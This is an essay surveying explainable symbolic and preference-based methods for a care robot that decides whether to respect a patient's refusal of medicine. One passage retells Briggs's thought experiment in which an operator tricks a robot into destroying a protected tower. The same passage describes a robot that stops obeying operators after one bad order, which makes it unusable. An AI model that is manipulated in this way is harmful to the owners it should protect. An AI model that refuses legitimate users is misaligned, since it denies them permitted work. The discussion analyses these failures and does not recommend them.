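*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, a tool that traces the rules behind the conclusions in each answer set but omits every "not" condition, so it would leave this line out. Cabalar and colleagues defend the omission with the example of a light that stays off for 20 steps, where a full explanation would have to include every combination of actions that could have turned it on. The omission is sensible for a light but less so for a moral exception. In Case A, xclingo would explain the decision by the refusal and the patient's competence, without mentioning harm. A nurse could reasonably infer that a competent patient's refusal always settles the decision, which is wrong in Case B.

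Arias and colleagues found the same gap when they compared the two tools on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure. s(CASP)'s explanation for the choice of an ACE inhibitor included the lack of evidence that the patient was pregnant or had a history of angioedema, a dangerous kind of swelling, so a doctor could check both. xclingo's explanation included neither. s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds, while xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds because it had to process all 1,024 of the program's answer sets, which differed in treatments irrelevant to the question. Other tools can also explain why a statement is false. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, 2023) improves one of them, xASP, which explains why a statement is true or false using as few assumptions as possible.

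Both s(CASP) and xclingo let builders write the English sentences themselves, and neither checks whether the sentences are accurate. If the builders translate "competent" as "the patient understands the risks", that claim will appear in the tree even when a nurse entered "competent" because the patient could state the date.

A faithful tree can also be incomplete. Suppose the staff have added the rule that a misled patient's refusal does not count, and somebody has misled a patient who also faces serious harm. A tree that mentions only the harm is faithful, but if the patient's family proves that the harm is mild, the robot will still tell the nurse because the patient was misled. s(CASP) can also generate the tree that uses the added rule, so the robot's interface should offer it to anyone who wants to contest the decision.

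### From symbols to transparency

The argument that symbolic programs are transparent goes roughly as follows.

1. The program stores its moral knowledge in symbols, such as "competent", that stand for things people already talk about.
2. People can therefore read and understand this knowledge.
3. The program reaches every decision by applying the knowledge in explicit steps.
4. A tool can record the steps, which gives people a faithful account that they can follow.
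5. People who have such an account can judge whether the decision was justified.

People can read a program with three rules, but a large program is harder to understand, partly because the relevant rules could be anywhere in it. To find out when the robot respects a refusal, a reader has to find every rule that can derive "overridden". The heart-failure program encodes nearly 80 pages of guidelines, and the explanation for choosing one drug takes up about 25 lines.

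Cabalar and colleagues accept that explanations become harder to read as a set of rules grows. They therefore let programmers label the steps that should appear, and xclingo skips the rest. This shortens the tree, but a programmer then decides what the nurse will not see. Fandinno and Schulz list the size and the number of possible explanations as open problems, and suggest that a tool could ask users questions to find the explanation they need.

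A bigger problem with the claim that the program reaches its decisions in explicit steps is that somebody first has to turn the situation into symbols. Suppose missing the dose gives the patient a one in fifty chance of a stroke. One nurse enters "serious_harm" and another does not. The robot then produces the tree for Case B for the first nurse and the tree for Case A for the second. Both trees are correct derivations, but neither contains the judgment that decided the outcome, which is whether a 2% risk of a stroke counts as serious harm. MedEthEx's scores for autonomy also depend on a judgment that they don't show.

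Builders can make part of this encoding step explicit. *The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, describes a way to represent norms in two tables, one connecting situations to features and one connecting features to decisions. The care robot's three rules cover only the step from features to decisions. The builders could add some of the step from situations to features with a rule like this.

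```
serious_harm :- stroke_risk_percent(R), R >= 2.
```

The tree would then end with the size of the risk, and a nurse who disagreed could dispute the threshold. The heart-failure program works this way when it derives a diagnosis from a measurement of how well the heart pumps. Competence is harder because there is no comparable measurement. Since every tree has to end somewhere, the aim should be to end it with facts that people can check and mostly agree on. Where that isn't possible, the program could at least record who entered the fact and on what grounds. If a neural network judges competence from a conversation, its output will appear at the end of a branch as though it were a fact, even if the rules above it are clear.

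The recorded steps can also omit a choice between answer sets. In the program where competence and serious harm each block the other, Case B has one answer set for each decision. xclingo would explain "respect" by the patient's competence and "tell_nurse" by the serious harm. Neither explanation gives a reason to prefer one answer set to the other, though each looks complete. If the robot acts on the first answer set the solver finds, a faithful explanation would have to include the solver's search order.

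s(CASP) gives more warning of this. Arias and colleagues illustrate it with Bob, who goes to the opera unless he stays at home, and stays at home unless he goes to the opera. If a user asks why Bob goes to the opera, the tree contains the assumption that he goes to the opera. The care robot's tree would have the same circle.

```
the robot should respect the refusal, because
    the patient is competent, and
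    there is no evidence that the robot should tell the nurse, because
        missing the dose does serious harm, and
        it is assumed that the robot should respect the refusal.
```

A careful reader can see that the conclusion is listed among the reasons for itself, and that the program therefore sets no priority between competence and harm.

### Explaining why a norm lost

Proof trees are also less informative when a solver selects an answer set because it has the lowest penalty, as in Hatschka and colleagues' program for obligations. The selection depends on a comparison with the rejected answer sets, and a proof tree for the selected one does not show that comparison. When Cabalar and colleagues published xclingo, it could not yet handle this kind of minimisation properly.

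Argumentation is an alternative that represents reasons as arguments that attack one another. *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain why a more important norm overrides a less important one. Its example has three norms for drivers, ranked by importance.

1. Do not overtake another car.
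2. If the other car appears obstructed, overtake it.
3. If the other car is in a danger zone, do not overtake it.

Suppose the other car appears obstructed and is in a danger zone. The method works out what the norms would require for each subset of these facts, as if the facts in that subset were the only ones.

| Facts considered | What the norms require |
|---|---|
| none | do not overtake |
| danger zone | do not overtake |
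| obstructed | overtake |
| obstructed, danger zone | do not overtake |

An argument can attack another if it uses more facts and reaches a different result. In a short dispute of this kind, the first argument is that the driver should not overtake. The second is that the driver should overtake because the other car appears obstructed. The third is that the driver should not overtake because the other car is also in a danger zone. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, they can always find an explanation when the norms require or forbid something.

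For Case B, the dispute would contain two arguments: the robot should respect the refusal because the patient is competent, but it should tell the nurse because the harm is serious. This seems closer than the first proof tree to what a good nurse would tell the patient, because it includes the patient's side. However, the number of subsets doubles with each additional fact, so 20 facts produce more than a million. The dispute also takes the ranking of the norms for granted, so it can show a patient that harm outranked competence but not why it should.

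Liao and colleagues apply argumentation to disagreements between the people a machine's behaviour affects. In one of their examples, a smart house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The argument for the state is that the house should report a crime, and the argument for the parents is that this is not a matter for the law. Their program, Jiminy, accepts an argument only if it can reject every argument against it. If this does not resolve the dilemma, the program combines the parties' norms, which can produce new arguments. As a last resort, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in the situation.

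An explanation from Jiminy could therefore include which objections failed and whether they failed on their merits or because somebody else had priority, which the parents would probably want to know. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still leave two options equally justified, and weigh this against the benefit of easily generated explanations.

### Whether people benefit from explanations

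Even a faithful explanation helps only if people can use it to judge the decision, which experiments can test. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations from a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. The participants did not have diabetes but imagined that they did. A rule-based explanation gave the thresholds at which the advice would change, such as a temperature. An example-based explanation described a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved correct, and a different situation in which other advice had proved correct.

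The researchers ran two experiments, each with 45 people in three groups of 15. One group received rules, one received examples and one received no explanation. Everyone practised on 18 situations, then 30 test situations followed. In the first experiment, participants predicted the system's advice and named the factor that decided it. In the second, the system followed partly incorrect rules and was right only two thirds of the time. For example, it recommended a higher dose above 31°C when the correct threshold was 26°C. Participants received feedback during practice, so they could learn when to ignore the advice.

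| Measure | Rules, compared with no explanation | Examples, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | better | no significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Feeling of understanding | higher | no significant difference |
| Following the advice, right or wrong | more often | more often |
| Making correct decisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |

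Rules helped people identify what the system had relied on, which is what somebody contesting a decision needs first. But people's sense of how well they understood the system did not correlate significantly with their performance on either test. Both kinds of explanation also made people follow the advice more often without making their decisions significantly more accurate. With groups of 15, the experiments could easily have missed moderate benefits. The persuasive effect of rules was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the analysis excluded one participant who had mostly ignored the advice. The effect of examples was much clearer (p < 0.001).

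This is a particular concern for case-based moral programs. If a precedent makes a nurse more willing to accept the robot's decision, right or wrong, citing precedents could weaken the human check it is meant to support. van der Waa and colleagues suggest that neither style improved decisions because both give details about a single decision but not its rationale. A moral precedent with a recorded reason might do better, since it contains some of that rationale.

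Explanations might also affect whether people think a decision is fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, examined this in three studies, using invented cases in which an algorithm decided against someone. The decisions concerned loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. They varied the style of explanation. One style cited the most similar case in the algorithm's training data, and another listed how strongly each piece of information had influenced the result.

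Explanation style affected perceived justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect it had. Patients on a ward would normally see only the style their robot uses, so these results give little reason to expect switching from rules to cases to make its decisions seem fairer. Participants also worried about arbitrariness, loss of dignity and generalisation. The worry about generalisation could apply to precedents too, since a patient may resent a decision that depends on what happened to somebody else.

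Binns and colleagues chose not to examine how accurately the explanations described a model's actual logic. That is reasonable in a study of perceptions, but it means a false explanation could have seemed as fair as a true one.

Neither paper tested a program that gives moral advice, although freezing a bank account raises moral questions. The insulin experiments relied on each situation having a correct dose, so researchers could not score contested refusals in the same way. They could still give nurses proof trees or precedents with a planted error, such as a serious harm recorded as mild, and count how many nurses find it.

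## New cases that the case base or the rules did not foresee

Rules and precedents contain only the factors that somebody thought to write down, and patients sometimes refuse medicine for reasons that nobody on the staff anticipated. A case can be new to a program in four ways.

| Kind of novelty | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | Known factors occur together for the first time | Case E, where a competent and informed patient faces serious harm |
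| New strength | A known factor is stronger or weaker than before | Missing the dose does moderate harm |
| New factor | The vocabulary has a word for it, but no decided case contains it | Somebody has misled the patient |
| Missing word | The vocabulary cannot express the factor | The patient promised a dying friend never to take this drug |

New combinations of factors are unavoidable once there are more than a few factors, but the case description still contains everything relevant. When a factor has a new strength, the description may not record it. If the only grades of harm are mild and serious, a nurse has to record moderate harm as one of them, and nothing in the program's input shows that the harm was moderate.

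In GenEth's fourth driving case, an ethicist caught this problem. A bale of hay is in the driver's lane, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The scale for preventing harm ran from −1 to 1, but the ethicist judged that this case needed −2 to 2. GenEth then widened the scale, as Anderson and Anderson describe, but it could not have detected that the old scale was too short.

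### A patient who is fasting

In Case F, a competent patient refuses a dose because of a religious fast, and missing the dose does serious harm. The case is otherwise the same as Case B. The staff might disagree because the fast may be central to how the patient has chosen to live, but many religions exempt the sick from fasting, and the dose might be able to wait until sunset.

| Technique | With a word for fasting | Without one |
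|---|---|---|
| Nearest case | tell the nurse | tell the nurse |
| Three-rule program | tell the nurse | tell the nurse |
| Reason model | open | tell the nurse |

A program that copies the nearest case picks Case B, however much weight its builders give to fasting. Neither stored case involves a fast, so fasting adds the same amount to the distance from each. Case A is further away because it also differs in harm and information. If a program adds up weighted differences, a factor absent from every stored case cannot affect which case is nearest.

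The three-rule program derives "overridden" from the serious harm and notifies the nurse. If somebody enters "fasting" as a fact, it appears in the answer set, but no rule uses it. The proof tree is the same as for Case B, so a nurse who read it would not learn that the patient was fasting.

The reason model does better, provided that fasting counts as a factor for respecting the refusal. The decision in Case B ranked serious harm above competence. If the robot tells the nurse in Case F, it ranks serious harm above competence and fasting together. If it respects the refusal because of both factors, it ranks them together above serious harm. Neither decision contradicts Case B, which did not involve fasting, so the model allows either. The robot still cannot justify respecting the refusal by competence alone, since that would reverse the ranking in Case B.

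Whoever decides Case F has to record the reason carefully. If a nurse respects the refusal and records only "fasting" as the reason, fasting will outrank serious harm in later cases. The robot would then have to respect a confused fasting patient's refusal, unless someone had recorded confusion as a factor in favor of telling the nurse.

If the case descriptions have no word for fasting, Case F has the same description as Case B. The reason model then requires the robot to tell the nurse and cites Case B as a binding precedent. This explanation is faithful and refers to a real decision, but it leaves out the patient's reason for refusing.

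*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) gives a legal example of a new factor. A court has decided that a park's ban on vehicles covers mopeds, because the danger from their speed matters more than their recreational use. That decision also applies to an equally dangerous motorised scooter. An ambulance has an emergency function that no court has weighed, so the precedents do not settle whether the ban covers it.

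Heydari and Leowald expect such open areas to shrink as precedents accumulate. This depends on new factors appearing more slowly than new decisions. Each new factor doubles the number of pairs of opposing reasons, though existing precedents settle some of the new pairs immediately. For example, Case A implies that competence and fasting together outrank mild harm, but it doesn't settle whether they outrank serious harm, the comparison needed in Case F.

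### Harms that no rule derives

The closed-world assumption causes a different problem, because a program that cannot derive a harm acts as if there were none. Briggs illustrates this in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with an imagined robot whose one moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that belongs to someone other than its operator.

The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, and it knocks the tower over. Its moral rule is fine, but no other rule connects going straight with destroying a tower. The builders can add one, but they would also have to cover cases where the red tower might be hidden behind another or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. Each new action the robot can perform, such as throwing things, adds more cases.

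*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) describes such difficulties as well-known limits of purely symbolic methods. It mentions the ramification problem, which concerns the indirect effects of actions; the qualification problem, which concerns the endless conditions that can stop a rule from applying as expected; and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, which is the slow work of getting what people know into a program.

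The cautious program that uses "-serious_harm" protects a patient whose harm nobody has recorded, but it does not help in Case F, where the harm is recorded but the fast is missing from the program. The builders could treat religious reasons the same way they treat serious harm.

```
tell_nurse  :- serious_harm, -religious_reason.
ask_patient :- serious_harm, not religious_reason,
               not -religious_reason.
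```

If nobody has recorded whether the refusal is religious, the robot now asks the patient. The staff still have to decide what the robot should do if the answer is yes. The program would need another pair of rules for a patient who refuses because of a promise to a friend, since it can only mark a term as unknown if the term is already in the program.

A more general rule could require the system to ask for the patient's reason and to refer the case to a person if the staff have not considered that reason.

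```
refer :- refuses, not familiar_reason.
```

This covers the fast and the promise without naming either. However, a person or a program has to decide whether a patient's answer matches a familiar reason. If a speech system classifies "it's Ramadan" as "not hungry", the robot will carry on as before.

Some programming languages report an error when no rule applies to a case. Heydari and Leowald build on Catala, a language for writing statutes as general rules with exceptions. Each rule gives one of four results.

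| Exceptions that apply | General condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one | either | the exception's conclusion |
| two or more | either | a conflict error |
| none | true | the general conclusion |
| none | false | a gap error |

Suppose the general rule is to respect a competent patient's refusal, and the exception is to tell the nurse about serious harm. If the patient is not known to be competent and the harm is mild, Catala reports a gap, whereas the three-rule program derives neither decision. Case F produces no error, because exactly one exception applies. If the staff add an exception for religious fasts, two exceptions apply to it and Catala reports a conflict. The errors therefore help people find gaps and conflicts among the factors they wrote down, but do not reveal a missing factor.

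### How learned principles do on the next case

More cases should help, and GenEth's driving example allows a rough check of how much. Anderson and Anderson print the principle as it develops over the first four cases, so each later case can test a principle learned without it.

| Next case | Cases learned from | The principle's choice | The ethicist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver drifts in and out of the lane | 1 | leave the driver in control | take control |
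| Driver speeds to a hospital | 2 | leave the driver in control | leave the driver in control |
| Hay ahead, vehicle close behind | 3 | leave the driver in control | take control |
| Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit | 4 | leave the driver in control | take control |
| Person ahead, driver not braking | 4 | leave the driver in control | take control |

The principle leaves the driver in control in all five cases, which is right in one of them. In the last case, the car would hit somebody. The principle still leaves the driver in control because, at that stage, it allows an option to be up to three points worse at preventing harm, and this one is two points worse.

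These were teaching cases, and an ethicist has little reason to teach a program what it already gets right, so the score would probably be better for ordinary driving. But people would most want help with unfamiliar cases, and GenEth gives the same kind of answer whether or not any training case resembles the new one. Anderson and Anderson do call the principle's decisions about untested cases provisional.

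Adding a feature to the vocabulary does not necessarily change any decisions. The hospital case added two features, but GenEth's principle stayed the same because it already gave the right answer for that case. Further cases were needed before the principle used either feature.

GenEth has a help system that suggests what type of case might refine the principle. Anderson and Anderson (2015) mention this feature in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* but do not test whether its suggestions find serious mistakes. The feature could be valuable because builders could use it to look for mistakes before the robot encounters the relevant cases.

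The same paper's test had 28 questions, about 11 of them new to the system, but the paper gives no separate score for the new ones. The four outside ethicists gave about 44 answers to the new questions and disagreed with the system 17 times in the whole test, so their agreement with it on the new questions could be anywhere from 61% to 100%. One new question changed a training case slightly by removing the vehicle behind the driver. Small changes like this are a good way to test whether a program responds to the facts that matter, but a single such question provides little evidence.

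Few tests of these programs use held-out or altered cases. MoralDM and its successor were tested on held-out dilemmas, but people had already described each one in terms the programs could use. These experiments test new combinations of facts, but not how a program behaves when its vocabulary lacks a term for something important.

Pooling cases from several programs would be an easy way to get more, but the programs may describe their cases differently. Wallach (2007) observes in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that Truth-Teller and SIROCCO represent cases differently, so they cannot readily share them. Wallach also calls MedEthEx's setting "a very confined ethical universe". No combination of MedEthEx's scores can be new, so any unforeseen feature of a case would have to be something the scores leave out.

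### When none of the old decisions fits

Even if Case B is the right precedent for Case F, the best action may be one that no stored case contains, such as the robot offering to bring the dose after sunset. Case-based reasoning has a step for adapting old solutions, but most of these moral programs either choose between fixed options or leave the adapting to the reader. Truth-Teller's graders complained about this when they asked for "what if" analysis.

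Anderson and Anderson imagine a scenario in which the robot EthEl is more flexible. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and EthEl accepts because the delay doesn't matter much yet. When waiting longer would soon leave him in pain, EthEl reminds him again. When he ignores the reminder, EthEl explains the problem and then informs a nurse.

This approach would handle Case F fairly well if the harm took until midnight to develop. EthEl would wait, remind the patient after sunset and probably never need to tell the nurse, although nobody had written a rule about fasting. But EthEl would treat a fast exactly like a conversation. If the harm developed by noon, it would tell the nurse at the same point in both cases, and the patient's religious reason would not affect the decision. Anderson and Anderson offer the scenario only as an illustration.

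### Revising the words, the rules and the old cases

The word "harm" is also ambiguous in Case F. The staff meant medical harm when they wrote the rules, but the patient may believe that breaking the fast would harm them more than missing a dose. The program cannot resolve this because the rules don't specify whose view of harm counts.

Louise Dennis and colleagues found the same kind of open texture when they formalised the UK Highway Code. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises this work. Some rules, such as the instruction to "be considerate to other road users", rely on norms that the Code does not state. The Code also permits some behaviour that ordinary norms would not, such as driving at night without headlights in well-lit areas, so a car could obey every explicit rule and still drive inconsiderately.

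One remedy is to revise the rules after seeing what happens. In the same collection, Mehdi Dastani describes a method that revises norms using records of agents' behaviour. The revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals at separating behaviour that served the system's objectives from behaviour that did not. This is some of the better evidence that revision works, but the method requires a measurable objective. A hospital can count missed doses, but not wrongly overridden refusals. If it revised the robot's rules to reduce missed doses, the robot would probably call the nurse more often, whether or not that was right.

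Explicit rules can also expose an organisation's long-standing errors. Heydari and Leowald report that work with Catala uncovered a bug in the software that a French agency used to calculate family benefits. The software departed from the legislature's intent on some fine distinctions, and this became visible only when people formalised the law. The agency's case was easier than the hospital's because the agency had a statute to compare the software with.

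Old cases also need revision whenever the staff add a factor. Suppose they add "fasting" after Case F. Nobody asked the patient in Case B about fasting, so under the closed-world assumption the case base treats that patient as not fasting. If the patient was fasting and the staff knew it, then they ranked serious harm above competence and fasting together. Case B would then settle Case F, and the robot would have to tell the nurse. Whether Case F is open can therefore depend on a fact that nobody wrote down. The staff should ask the people who made the old decisions whether the new factor was present, and mark it as unknown in cases they don't remember.

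### When to ask a person

The techniques can signal that a robot should hand a decision over when precedents leave the case open, rules conflict or don't cover it, a relevant fact is unknown, or the patient's reason is unfamiliar. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* adds that statistical methods are well suited to finding what is normal in a set of observations, and asks whether learned models could have a role alongside rules. Such a model could flag unusual patients, but it might flag a rare blood type that is irrelevant to the refusal. It might also miss fasting if that is common on the ward, even if nobody has decided how much fasting should count.

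Telling the nurse is itself one of the disputed options, so the robot could first ask the patient whether they would take the dose later, or whether it may mention the fast to somebody. If there is time, it could also ask an adviser about the case without identifying the patient.

Missing a reason to tell the nurse is probably more dangerous than missing a reason to respect the refusal. In Case F, the robot wrongly ignores the fast, but a nurse comes to the bedside and can find out about it. Suppose instead that the harm is mild, a visitor is threatening the patient, and the program cannot represent threats. It respects the refusal as in Case A, and nobody on the staff finds out. The builders should therefore look hardest for missing factors that favour telling the nurse.

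A robot that asks too often is not much use either. Briggs develops the example of the soda cans to make this point.

1. One version of the robot believes everything the operator tells it. The operator claims that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green, and it knocks the tower over.
2. An improved version trusts its own sensors. The operator then claims that the owner has given the tower away, and this version knocks it over too.
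3. A third version stops believing an operator who gives an unethical order. No one can trick it, but users find it unusable because one honest mistake makes it stop listening.

Briggs suggests that the robot should state the consequence and let the operator respond. If the robot points out that going straight will destroy the red tower, an operator who had forgotten the tower will withdraw the order. The care robot could likewise tell a patient what missing the dose will do. This distinguishes some mistakes from deliberate choices, though the robot must still decide whether to believe the answer, which might be that the doctor has cancelled the prescription.

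Briggs also discusses a design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that lets an identified person override a robot's ethical module and keeps a record for later review. The override would help only if someone, such as a nurse, noticed that the robot was wrong about the fast. Briggs supports these points with thought experiments, which show how asking can go wrong but not how often it would improve decisions on a ward.

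### Factors that change direction

Moral particularists hold that a bigger list of factors might not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a strong version of their view, that there are no defensible moral principles, and a more cautious version, that there may be some but good moral judgment does not depend on having them.

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a reason for doing something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If you borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to the friend, but it may be no reason at all if you then learn that the friend stole it from a library. A patient's request that the robot keep a refusal secret is normally a reason not to tell the nurse. If the patient makes the request while a threatening visitor stands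 by the bed, it may be a reason to tell.

1. Whether a factor counts for or against an action can depend on the rest of the situation.
2. There is no complete list of the circumstances that can change its direction.
3. A program applies directions or conditions that people wrote down, or that it inferred from earlier cases.
4. It will therefore misjudge some cases, even if it has a word for every factor in them.

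The techniques differ in how well they cope with the first premise. ASP can represent the reversal directly.

```
reason_to_respect :- asks_for_secrecy, not threatened.
reason_to_tell    :- asks_for_secrecy, threatened.
```

A program that copies the nearest case can represent the effect of a threat on a request for secrecy by storing one case with a threat and one without. The reason model cannot do this directly, because each factor always favours the same side. The builders could add the threat as a separate factor that outweighs the request. This may give the right decision, but the request would still count as a reason for silence. With intermediate factors, the robot could instead first decide whether the request was made freely, and count it only if it was.

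GenEth has the most trouble with such cases because the clauses of its principle set only minimum scores. If an action passes a clause, raising its score on a duty can never make it fail, so more respect for autonomy never counts against an action. To handle a case where it should, the ethicist would have to split the feature in two, for example into respect for free choices and compliance with forced ones.

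So the first premise is a problem for particular designs, and builders can mostly work around it. Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, would add that a reversal only shows that somebody described the factor badly. On their view, the relevant factor is a freely made request, which always counts in favour of silence. Aleks Knoks's work on second-order reasons, which Ciabattoni and colleagues also summarise, suggests another description. A second-order reason is a reason for or against treating something else as a reason. The threat could then be a reason to disregard the request as well as a reason to tell the nurse, and the request itself would never become a reason to tell.

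The particularist can reply that "free" has the same problem. A request can be free but confused, or based on a lie, and each repair adds another condition. This is the qualification problem again, so the second premise is the important one. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) examines a similar challenge to bioethics, where many people deal with vague principles by specifying them more closely. The staff are doing this when they add a rule about fasting, and if morality cannot be codified, they will never finish adding rules.

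Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend generalism against several kinds of particularism in *Principled Ethics*, which was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But they accept that no moral principles work as mechanical procedures for producing correct judgments, and they expect people always to need judgment as well. The reviewer finds this plausible if the judges are ordinary humans and not enormously powerful computers. More computing power would not help the care robot much, though, because the robot would still have no information about a fast that nobody had entered.

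The two sides therefore disagree less about practice than about philosophy. Neither gives builders reason to expect a finite program to handle every refusal correctly. A narrow job still reduces the problem, because a robot that only delivers medicine will meet fewer relevant circumstances than a person will in a lifetime. The encyclopedia's entry calls moral principles "crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. The care robot has no such sensitivity, so even a convinced particularist could want it to keep its principles and pass unfamiliar refusals to somebody who can judge them.

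## Comparison with models learned from human preferences

The particularist Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could judge cases without moral principles. Marcello Guarini explored this suggestion with a small network that judged cases of killing and letting die without being given a principle to apply. He concluded that classifying cases might not require explicit principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify them. Similarly, a hospital that trained such a network on its staff's decisions could get verdicts without writing any rules, but it would have no rule to revise when a verdict looked wrong.

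Much of the later work uses preference models, which learn from people's choices between options. Like inductive logic programming, a preference model starts from decided cases, but it usually produces numbers instead of rules.

### How choices become weights

To build a preference model for the care robot, researchers could describe several hundred refusals to nurses and ask each time whether the robot should respect the refusal or tell a nurse. An algorithm would then find the weights for competence, harm and other features that make the nurses' choices most probable. A standard formula for this comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each option i has a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that somebody chooses i over j is

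P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

An option with three times the score of its rival therefore has a probability of 3/4. Researchers often calculate the scores from features. If uᵢ is the sum of the weights of the features that favour option i, and pᵢ = e^(uᵢ), the formula becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Suppose the algorithm gives competence a weight of 1.0 and serious harm 2.5. In Case B, telling the nurse scores 1.5 higher than the alternative, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The table also uses invented weights of 0.5 for being informed and 0.2 for mild harm.

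| Case | Sum for respecting the refusal | Sum for telling the nurse | Probability of telling the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: competent, informed, mild harm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| B: competent, serious harm | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| C: competent, mild harm | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| E: competent, informed, serious harm | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| F: competent, fasting, serious harm | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

The reason model leaves Case E open, but the preference model can settle it by adding weights learned from other cases. This works only if the considerations combine additively. They do not in MedEthEx's dilemma, because no fixed weights on its duties can treat a fully autonomous refusal as a barrier that other duties cannot outweigh. The builders could fix this by adding a separate feature for full autonomy, but only if they noticed the problem.

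Case F gets the same probability as Case B because none of the nurses' choices involved a fast, so the weight for fasting stayed at its starting value of zero. The probability of 0.82 depends only on the difference between the two sums, so it doesn't show that the case is unfamiliar. A Bayesian model could show this because it keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. If the weight for fasting might be anything from −2 to 2, the probability of telling the nurse might be anything from 0.97 to 0.38, and the robot could treat such a wide range as a reason to ask somebody.

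The meaning of the probability depends on the data. If each choice came from a different nurse, 0.82 estimates the share of nurses who would tell a colleague. If they all came from one nurse, it estimates how often that nurse would do so. It is not the probability that telling the nurse is right in either case. The robot can always take the option with the higher probability, so unlike the pill-sorting robot, it does not have to act at random.

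Developers of language models use the same formula to train reward models. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to give each response a score. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))),

where r is the network's score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Nobody has to supply a list of features, so the network can respond to anything in the text, including a patient's fast. It can also respond to something irrelevant, such as the length of a response, and there is no weight labelled "length" for a critic to find.

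### Voting on unavoidable crashes

The largest early models used data from the Moral Machine website, where people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the car should choose the outcome that society would vote for.

1. They took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. Each option has 23 features, most of which count characters of a certain type, such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs.
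2. They learned a set of weights for each person, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. They averaged everyone's weights into a single summary model.
4. In an emergency, the car would calculate the score of each available outcome and choose the highest.

The last step doesn't involve a vote, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, if the summary model describes the voters, the outcome with the highest score would be among the winners under a wide class of voting rules. These are the rules that ignore who cast which vote, treat all options alike and never penalise an option for moving up in somebody's ranking. Most common voting rules meet these conditions. The builders therefore don't have to decide which rule is fairest, but they do have to accept that averaging the weights is a fair way to combine people's preferences.

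On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model chose the same outcome as a simulated vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. The voters in the simulation were the individual models from the second step, so the test measures how much averaging those models changes the outcome, not how well any of the models predict real people's choices.

Those individual models are probably the weakest part of the system. The average person made about 14 choices, which is too few to determine 23 weights because many different sets would fit the same choices. In a separate simulation with artificial voters and ten features, the learned models produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data and point to a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh. Many participants in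 that project made as many as 100 choices each about who should receive donations, and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, reduced the need for data by letting the model learn about each person from other people. Their model assumes that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, vary around a group average:

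wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ).

Here wᵢ is person i's list of weights, and Σ describes how much people's weights differ and which weights tend to vary together. Someone who gives great weight to saving infants will probably do the same for pregnant women, so evidence about one weight is also evidence about the other. The model also replaces the list of characters with more abstract features, such as "old" or "female", that several characters share.

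Kim and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas. It learned from eight of each person's judgments and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose as the number of people in the group increased from 4 to 128, whereas a version that treated each person separately did not improve. In a hospital, this would let a new nurse get a usable personal model after making eight decisions, because the program would infer the nurse's other preferences partly from colleagues' decisions.

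The model's probabilities also seem to reflect how difficult a decision is. Among 1,727 people in the United States, answers took longer when the model's probability of swerving was close to 50%. An answer set does not show whether a decision was easy or close.

### A readable model that matched a neural network

A model with readable weights can predict people's moral choices almost as accurately as a neural network. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared the two on about 15 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their initial readable model had 22 weights, covering the characters, swerving and crossing illegally, and it predicted 75.6% of the choices held out of training. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8%.

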